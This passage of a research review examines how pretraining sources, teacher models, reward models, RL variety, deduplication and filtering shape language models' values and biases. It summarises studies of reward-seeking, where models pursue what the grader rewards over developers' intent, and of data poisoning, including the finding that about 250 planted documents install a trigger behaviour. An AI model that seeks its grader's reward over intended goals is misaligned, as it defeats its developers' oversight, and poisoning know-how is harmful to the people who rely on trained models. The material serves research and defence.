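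Still, knowing which company's model wrote the training answers may predict a model's values as poorly as knowing which newspaper its text came from. OpenAI models wrote the answers in both WildChat and Alpaca, yet WildChat's are mostly neutral and Alpaca's mostly supportive. Part of the reason may be the prompts, since WildChat's users asked about politics in their own words and Alpaca consists largely of set tasks. A cap on each company's share would count the two datasets as one source despite this difference.

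The opposite problem arises when different teachers give similar answers. UltraFeedback contains several models' answers to each prompt, but its pairs differ little in stance. According to 张, Schulman worried in the discussion with Patel that so many open models learn from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude that they all share its verbal habits. He was talking about style, but opinions could spread the same way. A developer who used five of these models as teachers might get the same opinions from all of them.

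Relying on one teacher has advantages, which helps explain why developers do it. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama and Olmo 3 base models on one kind of task and tested them on another. For example, they trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. In one approach, a larger model wrote new answers for the second task, and the researchers marked these as better than the original human ones.

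For news summaries, SFT on the teacher's answers gave the Llama model a win rate of 83% against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-5 nano, compared with 55% for SFT on the human-written summaries themselves. In a safety test, training on the teacher's answers with a preference method called KTO raised the proportion of Llama's responses that passed a moderation filter from 33% to 95.5%. Training on the teacher's answers also led to what the researchers call mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving nearly the same output. They measured this by sampling sixteen summaries for each of 500 prompts.

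The experiment measured quality, safety and variety of wording, so it doesn't show whether one teacher also narrows a model's opinions. A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same questions, with answers from one, three or ten teachers, and then compare the copies' stances. In a similar test with preference data, one group of annotators would choose the better answers for one copy, and several groups with different politics would choose them for another. Both tests would need to keep the total number of examples fixed, so that an effect of extra data isn't mistaken for an effect of variety.

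### Values that survive preference training

If post-training decided everything, two different base models would have the same values after identical post-training. But Tice and colleagues found that the effect of training on documents about AI remained after SFT and preference optimization. Reward models provide a second test. A developer usually makes one by training an existing language model on preference pairs to produce a score instead of text, so its scores should reflect the preferences of the people or models that labelled the pairs.

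In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. For each question, they had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

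When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

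Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, those ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models when they compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. It appeared in both the post-trained versions and the base models. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" also appeared in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and it generally grew with model size.

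#### How much preference data closes the gap

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical settings and data. With a dataset of 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed.

When the training samples ranged from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, larger samples left smaller gaps, and removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Bhatia and colleagues used far fewer pairs than that from both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. When Christian and colleagues built reward models on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap with either of the other two families.

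A large gap also remained in another team's Llama and Gemma reward models after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The training method was designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to write, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

#### Pretraining counts twice

The mathematics of preference training shows why this matters for the finished assistant. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training against a reward model is:

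P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here P_old is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward model's score, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers a and b, it follows that:

P_new(a) / P_new(b) = P_old(a) / P_old(b) × exp(β · (r(a) − r(b)))

Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love". If the reward model scores both equally, the ratio stays at 2. If it scores "love" one point higher and β is 1, the ratio falls to 2/e, or about 0.74. But a reward model built on the same base model may also score "freedom" higher, and training would then increase the original lean. Pretraining can therefore affect the result through both the starting model and the reward. Loosening the penalty would weaken only the first effect.

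These results don't show which pretraining sources made Llama and Gemma different. The two families differ in their data, filters, design and later training, and Christian and colleagues didn't vary any data mixture. They trained their own reward models from versions that Meta and Google had already turned into assistants, so some of the gap may come from those companies' post-training, even though the base models show it too. One-word answers are also very different from a stance on immigration.

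The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if post-training overrides pretraining only on subjects where its examples show a clear pattern. WildChat contains thousands of conversations about contested topics in which GPT-3.5 mostly declined to take a position, and models learned to do the same. Preference pairs rarely involve a choice between freedom and love, so the model keeps whichever the base model favoured. If this guess is right, a cap on pretraining sources would matter most for values that post-training doesn't address, and a questionnaire about well-known political controversies would be a poor way to detect the cap's effect.

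### Variety in reinforcement learning

A developer who accepts that post-training matters might apply a cap there too, by training on many kinds of task so that none dominates. In reinforcement learning, this variety can strengthen habits nobody intended to teach.

Training can spread a trait without rewarding it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes between generations. For a trait that one can read directly from an answer, such as agreeing with the user, it reduces to:

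change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user, and these happen to be correct more often than the rest. If a training step that rewards only correctness makes the agreeing answers 10% more likely, ω is 1.1 for them, their proportion rises to 44%, and the covariance is 0.04. A trait that never appears in the answers can't spread this way, which is one reason the starting model still matters. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, also discusses "rich-get-richer" dynamics in analysing how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning.

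Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates on 1,600 questions, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every suggestion in a separate test, even though all of those suggestions were wrong. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing, so the model learned to copy. Törnberg and Schimmel observed that assistants shift their political answers towards the apparent views of the person asking, and a similar process might contribute to this.

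The worry about variety is that it may favour reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader will reward instead of the task its developers intended. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and others, 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

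Adding variety to the training tasks weakens each narrow trick but leaves general strategies as strong as before. Suppose a developer grades 1,000 answers, split evenly across the kinds of task. With two kinds, a trick that works on only one can earn a reward at most 500 times. With a hundred kinds, it can do so at most ten times. But working out what the grader rewards can succeed on every task, so it can earn all 1,000 rewards in both cases. Honest competence at the tasks is also a general strategy, so variety could favour that instead. Which one training favours depends partly on how common each is at the start and how well it earns rewards.

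*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores the same idea with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. A commenter on the post points out that learning to seek reward in one environment must make the model more likely to do so in others, or the general strategy has no advantage.

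Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the grader's favored behavior more often.

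In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such change. Both studies compared less training with more, rather than narrow training with varied training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

A model's opinions may depend more on the grader than on the tasks. A developer could collect prompts from a thousand sources and still use one reward model to score every answer. A reward-seeking model would then tend to express whatever opinions the reward model scores highly, including any that the reward model inherited from its own base model. Capping each source's share of the prompts would not prevent this, because the grader would still be the main influence on the model's opinions.

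## Whether influence follows a source's share or its number of documents

A cap limits a source's share of the training text, so it can weaken the source's influence only if that influence depends on share. Influence may instead depend on dose, the number of documents or tokens of one kind that a model trains on. Dose in tokens equals share times total training tokens, so the two change in proportion if the size of the corpus is fixed, but not if it varies. For example, a publisher that supplies 1 billion tokens has a 1% share of a 100-billion-token corpus and a 0.2% share of a 500-billion-token one, but the dose is the same in both.

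The difference matters because a developer can meet a cap on a source's share in two ways. Removing some of the source's documents lowers both their number and their share. Adding text from other sources lowers only the share, which would achieve nothing if influence depends on the number of documents. Even removing documents would achieve little if a few hundred are enough for a source to have its full effect, since any ordinary cap leaves far more than that.

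### Evidence for dose

The best evidence that the number of documents matters comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training data that trained the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase.

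A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share varied by a factor of about 22 while the effect stayed about the same. A 1% cap in the largest run would allow a source 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,200 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

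Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the effect remained similar. So even among models of the same size, the number of documents mattered more than their share, at least over a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

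They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and added documents that made it switch from English to German. The planted documents' share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the effect depended mainly on how many the model had already trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned an assistant on a fixed number of planted examples, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

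Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuned models sometimes learned more from a fixed number of unusual examples when ordinary ones were mixed in, although some minimum number of unusual examples was still necessary. Yet in the earlier fine-tuning experiment on economic opinions, adding neutral examples halved the shift in a model's views. Fine-tuning results are therefore mixed on whether influence follows the number of examples or their share.

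The planted behaviours in these experiments are also much simpler than an opinion. Nothing in ordinary web text indicates what should follow the special phrase, so the rest of the corpus doesn't contradict the planted documents. Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the switch to German. They didn't test whether behaviours learned in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

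### Evidence for share

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that even a huge number of documents can have almost no effect if their share of the training data is too low. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with five facts: birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They trained models on a mixture of these biographies and educational web pages, then asked them to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

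A model with 410 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, from a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy on the biographies was close to zero when they made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the tokens, and 80% when they made up 40%.

More training barely helped at a 20% share. With four times as many training tokens, the model trained on each biography about 200 times and still learned almost nothing, whereas at a 40% share it needed only about 100 passes over each biography to reach 80%. A model with 70 million parameters also learned almost nothing at a 20% share, even after training on a smaller set of biographies about 3,000 times each.

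#### The capacity argument

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever reduces its average prediction error most. The argument has four steps:

1. Storing a biographical fact reduces the error whenever that fact comes up. The saving per unit of capacity is r × p, where r is the biographies' share of the text and p is how often the fact appears within the biographies.
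2. Storing another pattern from the web pages reduces the error on the rest of the text. The saving per unit is (1 − r) × w, where w is the value of the next most useful pattern. It is lower in larger models, which have already stored the more useful patterns.
3. The model uses its capacity where the saving is greater, so it learns the biographies only if r × p is larger than (1 − r) × w.
4. All the biographies are equally common, so they become worth learning at about the same share. This is why accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually.

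The table below uses made-up values, p = 10 and w = 5, to show how this works.

| Share of biographies | Saving from a biographical fact | Saving from a web pattern | Better use of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 | Web pattern |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.5 | Web pattern |
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.0 | Biographical fact |

Longer training doesn't change either saving, because all the data appears more often but in the same proportions. A larger model has a lower w, so it starts learning the biographies when they make up a smaller share of the training data. The experiments showed both patterns.

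#### Facts rather than sources

The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so it isn't strictly a threshold for the source's share. Gu and colleagues discarded some of the biographies but kept the share of biographical text the same, so each remaining biography appeared more often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 39.8% when they kept 56.25% of the biographies, but stayed near zero when they kept 62.5%, because each biography still appeared too rarely.

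They also tested real Wikipedia biographies, which made up 10% of the tokens. Adding short lists of each person's key facts, without raising that share, increased the number of facts the model learned by up to 20 times. A model can therefore learn much more from one source than from another with the same share.

A cap limits one source's tokens, but how often a model sees a fact also depends on the other sources that contain it. If five newspapers report the same fact equally often, halving one newspaper's share reduces the fact's frequency by only 10%. If a fact appears only in one specialist encyclopedia, halving that encyclopedia's share halves the fact's frequency, and a small model might no longer learn it. Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt changes with real sources, because these mix common and rare facts, some easier to learn than others.

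### The same text in a larger corpus

To test directly whether influence depends on the number of documents or their share, researchers could put the same documents into a small corpus and a large one, and train models of the same size on each. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* to study memorisation. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, using between 1 and 256 copies of each text. The inserted text came to 79.9 million tokens in both cases, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

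Models with 8 billion parameters memorised the texts less well on nearly all the tests when trained on the larger corpus. The number of copies and the model size were the same, so the lower share must have weakened memorisation, either because the copies were further apart or because the models had more other text to learn.

The timing of the texts also affected how much the model memorised. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the finished model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread evenly. The 6,400 examples of state media that changed Llama 2's answers also came at the end of pretraining.

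*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a mechanism that would explain these results. Each time a model trains on a fact, it becomes more likely to state that fact, but the gain fades as it trains on other text. Suppose the gain disappears after a billion tokens. Gains then build up if the fact appears every half a billion tokens, but not if it appears every two billion, however long training continues. Adding other publishers' text lengthens the gaps between appearances, so meeting a cap this way could weaken a source's influence without removing any of its documents.

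#### Why the number of documents can still look constant

Part of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Souly and colleagues may come from how developers scale models. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is roughly proportional to M^(−1.15), where M is the model's size. A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. If its developer also uses ten times as much text, as the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies, the number of times a fact must appear is multiplied by 10/14, or about 0.7.

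That number is nearly constant, even though frequency determines what each model learns. Over the range of model sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, the same calculation predicts that the required number would fall by slightly more than a third. However, the calculation extends a result about simple facts to a different kind of behaviour, and it doesn't explain why the effect barely changed when they trained models of one size on different amounts of text.

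Model capacity may explain the rest of the difference. The 1.28 million biographies contained 6.4 million separate facts, while the 250 planted documents all repeated one pattern. A single pattern takes up almost no capacity, so a model can learn it without losing much else.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict ordinary text after training on partly corrupted data. They did not measure the models' values. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately C × εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halving the share would halve this increase if a were 1 and cut it by three-quarters if a were 2. The fitted constants changed with model size and training time. Each comparison kept the total number of tokens fixed, so the corrupted share and the amount of corrupted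 data changed together.

### Preferences between companies

Graf and colleagues came closest to measuring opinions. They trained models on short texts that consistently favoured one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). Each model trained on ordinary web pages from Dolma 3 and 40 such texts about one pair, which were repeated to reach the intended share. The test used 20 new questions for each pair and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the added texts did so 52–55% of the time.

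The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the smallest trained on about 2.6 billion tokens and the largest on about 52 billion. The doses can be calculated from these totals and the shares. The table shows by how many percentage points the added texts raised the score before and after SFT.

| Model | Share | Dose in tokens | Increase in base model | Increase after SFT |
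|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At a share of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as much as the smaller one, so share alone doesn't explain the difference. The larger model was 20 times bigger and also trained on 20 times as many promotional tokens, so we can't tell from the table whether model size or the number of promotional tokens was responsible.

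Comparing models with similar doses helps a little. The model with 65 million parameters shifted by 18.6 points after 2.6 million promotional tokens, at a share of 0.1%. A model with 709 million parameters shifted by 17.6 points after about 2.8 million, at a share of only 0.01%. Similar doses had similar effects although the shares differed by a factor of ten. Three other pairs of models allow the same comparison:

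| Higher share | Increase | Lower share | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, 260,000 tokens at 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million parameters, 284,000 tokens at 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 150 million parameters, 600,000 tokens at 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters, 520,000 tokens at 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 150 million parameters, 6 million tokens at 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters, 5.2 million tokens at 0.01% | 18.7 |

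Across all four pairs, the average increase was 16.1 points at the higher share and 14.7 at the lower one, which suggests that the number of documents explains most of the effect. However, the model with the lower share was about nine to eleven times larger in each pair. If larger models learn more from each document, as Wei and colleagues found for memorisation, their size could hide much of the loss from a lower share. Separating the effects of share and model size would require models of one size trained on corpora of different sizes, as in *Hubble*.

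The effect also levels off. In the largest model, raising the dose from 5.2 million to 52 million tokens added only 0.3 points, perhaps because the texts were so repetitive. If each had about 50 tokens, all 40 together contained only 2,000, and the highest dose repeated them about 26,000 times. A newspaper that published 52 million tokens of varied arguments might have a larger effect. But for this base model, a cap that cut the share from 0.1% to 0.01% would have made almost no difference, and a 1% cap would have allowed all of the promotional text.

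SFT reduced the effect far more than a smaller share did. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after SFT, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, the increases after SFT were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points across a hundredfold range of shares, so share no longer had a clear effect. This fits the view that post-training determines a model's values, although the SFT data consisted of safety examples and general chat, not arguments for the rival companies.

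### Which of these a political opinion resembles

None of these experiments measured political opinions, so the answer is an inference. A well-known political issue differs from the special phrase in the poisoning experiments because a corpus already contains many documents on both sides of it. It also differs from the biographies because supporting or opposing a policy is one general pattern rather than millions of separate facts. Limited capacity therefore probably doesn't stop a model from learning that many people support environmental protection.

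Questions with two competing answers offer a closer comparison. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions, some correct and others following one consistent false rule. When both were equally common, the models generally did not favor the correct one, and this held in models of up to 3 billion parameters. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, it did so in 90%.

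The balance between the rival answers mattered. If each answer had its full effect after a fixed number of documents, the 60/40 mixture should have produced a tie, but it did not. Consistency also mattered. When errors followed no rule, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, even though correct and false solutions were equally common. A publisher that always takes the same position might similarly have more influence than an equal amount of text with scattered objections. But mathematical rules are much tidier than political arguments, so the comparison is limited.

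If opinions work like this, they depend mainly on each side's share of the documents on an issue, which is what Ceron and colleagues measure. Suppose a full corpus has about a million documents that take a side on environmental protection, with the same balance as their RefinedWeb sample. Adding 250 opposing documents would change the stance by about 0.0004. But on an obscure local dispute with 100 supporting documents and 20 opposing ones, the same 250 documents would change the stance from +0.67 to −0.46.

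Medical misinformation is a possible counterexample, because it competes with a large amount of accurate text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with false medical claims, and the models became more likely to repeat medical errors. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% in this experiment. But 0.001% of the corpus could be a much larger share of the text about a particular treatment, so the result may fit the idea that the balance within a subject matters, though it can't confirm that idea.

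A cap on each source's share of the whole corpus would not control this balance, just as it would not limit state media in small languages. Documents that took a side on environmental protection made up at most 0.6% of the RefinedWeb sample, so one source could supply all of them and stay within a 1% cap.

Capping sources by subject would deal with that case, but it would help less with obscure issues, where a few hundred documents might be enough to influence the model and could come from several publishers. Limiting every source to 420,000 tokens of a 260-billion-token corpus would require a cap of 0.00016% and at least 620,000 sources to fill the corpus. Even then, two publishers on the same side could together supply twice that amount.

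## Deduplication, filtering and stereotypes

Models learn stereotypes partly from how often their training text connects a group with a trait. A joke about women drivers that appears on 5,000 websites counts 5,000 times, so removing the copies might weaken the stereotype. Removing the most hateful text might also weaken it. *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) assumes that removing duplicated text reduces bias, but it cites a finding about how many duplicates harm a model, not about prejudice.

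The effect of deduplication on a stereotype should depend on which documents have copies. Suppose a corpus has 900 different documents that call a nurse "she" and 100 that call a nurse "he". If every document appears three times, the ratio of "she" to "he" documents is 9 both before and after deduplication. If only the "she" documents appear three times, deduplication lowers the ratio from 27 to 9. If only the "he" documents have copies, and each appears five times, deduplication raises the ratio from 1.8 to 9, which makes the stereotype stronger.

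### Copies with the same wording

Much of today's practice goes back to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which used one method for exact copies of passages and another for near-copies of whole documents.

To find exact copies, their software joins all the documents into one long sequence and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Repeated passages then sit next to each other in the list. In "banana", for example, the sorted list has "ana" directly before "anana", so "ana" occurs twice. The software scans the list once to find every repeated passage of at least 50 tokens and deletes the repeats.

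Exact matching of whole pages misses those that differ only in a name or a date, such as automatically generated adverts for flights. To find these, Lee and colleagues broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. They defined the similarity of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Comparing every pair would take too long, so a technique called MinHash shrinks each document's runs to a short signature and picks out pairs whose signatures partly match. With their settings, it picks out a pair with similarity s with this probability:

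1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that two documents become candidate duplicates is about 2% for a similarity of 0.6, 30% for 0.7 and over 99% for 0.8. The software then compares the candidates token by token and groups those that are nearly identical.

Near-copies made up 3% of the documents in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews, a news corpus in which many websites carried the same article. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and had each write 100,000 passages without a prompt. The model trained on the original corpus copied 1.9% of its output from the training data, counting only stretches of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-copies from the corpus cut this to 0.19%, and removing exact copies cut it to 0.14%.

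That tenfold reduction was in memorisation. Lee and colleagues didn't study what kind of text they had removed, so it doesn't show whether stereotypes became rarer. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the FineWeb-2 corpus, reports that deduplication usually improved ordinary performance, but by very different amounts in different languages.

### Pythia with and without duplicates

The Pythia models come closest to a controlled test of deduplication's effect on gender bias. Each size has one version trained on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated Pile. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these pairs.

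The test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A model is neutral on a pair if it gives neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The score is the percentage of pairs on which the model is neutral, so a higher score means less gender bias.

The researchers left out sentences containing words that the Pile links to one gender. They scored each word w as follows:

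δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

PMI(w, g) is log [p(w, g) / (p(w) × p(g))], which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. In the results below, every word in the test sentences has a δ between −0.65 and 0.65. ChatGPT wrote three of the five sets of sentences, each with a different maximum length. The other two sets are the sentences that remained from Winobias and Winogender, two older tests about occupations.

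The table shows how many percentage points the score rose or fell with deduplication.

| Parameters | Up to 5 words | Up to 10 words | Up to 20 words | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | +6.7 | +7.2 | +4.5 | +7.8 | +2.8 |
| 160 million | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| 410 million | −17.1 | +0.4 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| 1.4 billion | −5.5 | −4.8 | −6.8 | −3.7 | −18.7 |
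| 2.8 billion | +4.6 | +1.9 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 6.9 billion | +6.5 | +0.3 | +7.9 | −3.9 | +9.4 |
| 12 billion | −11.7 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | +1.9 |

Belem and colleagues found no consistent trend. They point out that bias increased in the models with 410 million and 12 billion parameters and decreased in those with 70 million and 6.9 billion. They don't mention the models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which became more biased on all five tests.

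The score fell by an average of 1.3 points across all the tests and models. Treating the seven pairs as independent experiments gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 3. A large general benefit from deduplication is therefore unlikely, but the data are consistent with a small benefit or a moderate harm.

Much of the variation may be chance. On the shortest sentences, the seven models trained on the original Pile scored from 12% to 31%, with no clear relation to size, despite training on the same text. The two with the highest scores fell the most after deduplication, and the one with the lowest score rose. Luck would produce this pattern if it partly determined each score, because an unusually high or low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The Winogender set also has only 107 sentence pairs, so a change of 1.9 points means two pairs.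 With one model per size and version, nobody can tell how much two training runs on identical data would have differed.

Deduplication didn't consistently favour one gender either. On the shortest sentences, the original 12-billion-parameter model preferred "she" more often than "he" by 21 percentage points, and the deduplicated version did so by 49 points. On Winobias, both versions preferred "he" more often, and deduplication widened the gap from 55 to 72 points.

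The test also deliberately avoids stereotypes. It measures a general preference for "he" or "she", so deduplication could weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" without changing the score. Bias in a model's probabilities also may not match bias in what it writes. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) studies a training method that limits how much any single example can influence a model, which is a bit like capping every document. It found that the two measures of bias didn't agree, and concluded that the method isn't enough to make outputs fair.

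### Copies in meaning

Deduplication methods that compare wording keep documents that express the same stereotype in different words. This could matter more as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that texts with the same meaning act more like exact duplicates in more capable models, because they change the model's weights in the same way.

Semantic deduplication finds texts with similar meanings. A trained model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software sorts the embeddings into clusters so it only has to compare texts within a cluster. If several texts in a cluster are closer together than a chosen threshold, it keeps one and discards the rest.

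Deduplication software may treat two texts as duplicates if they differ mainly in whether the surgeon is a man or a woman. Someone has to decide which one to keep, and a rule that usually kept the text about the man would strengthen a stereotype.

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this choice with images in *FairDeDup*. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on the full LAION-400M, a dataset collected from the web, and on two versions cut to half its size by semantic deduplication. The two versions used different rules for which images to keep. SemDeDup, an existing method, keeps the image furthest from the centre of its cluster. FairDeDup, their own method, uses a list of 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. It finds the description that the images already kept from a cluster match least well, then keeps the image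 closest to that description.

The researchers then measured how often the models recognised people in 52 categories, mostly occupations, and compared the rates between groups. The table shows the average gap across categories and the largest gap, both in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Measure | Full dataset | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | Average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
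| Masculine and feminine appearance | Largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Middle-aged and older | Largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

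SemDeDup widened the gender gaps, had mixed effects on skin tone and slightly narrowed the age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. Both methods removed half the data and left accuracy on standard tests within a percentage point of the original, so the choice of which copy to keep affected fairness but barely changed general ability.

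The average gaps are small, though, and with one model per version, some of these differences could be due to chance. More direct evidence comes from a smaller set of images labelled for gender, skin tone and age. SemDeDup reduced the proportion of people labelled as women, non-binary or another gender from 32.9% to 31.9%, while FairDeDup reduced it to 32.3%. The difference between the methods was statistically significant across ten runs with different random starting points.

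FairDeDup balances each cluster separately because balancing the whole dataset at once could make up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping extra female nurses. The overall number of women would look right, but the link between gender and occupation would be stronger than before. Separate balancing fails if the clusters divide people by gender. For example, if male and female dancers fall into different clusters, the method can't balance them against each other.

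### Removing toxic sentences

Filtering selects text by content rather than frequency, but it also shrinks the corpus. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, separated these two effects. They used a small model similar to BERT and a corpus of about 100 million words of speech to children, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. Training took about 30 GPU hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two stereotype tests based on paired sentences.

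The researchers classified 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. When they removed these sentences, the model became clearly less biased and slightly worse at language tasks. When they removed the same number of non-toxic sentences instead, the language scores fell by about as much, but the bias fell less.

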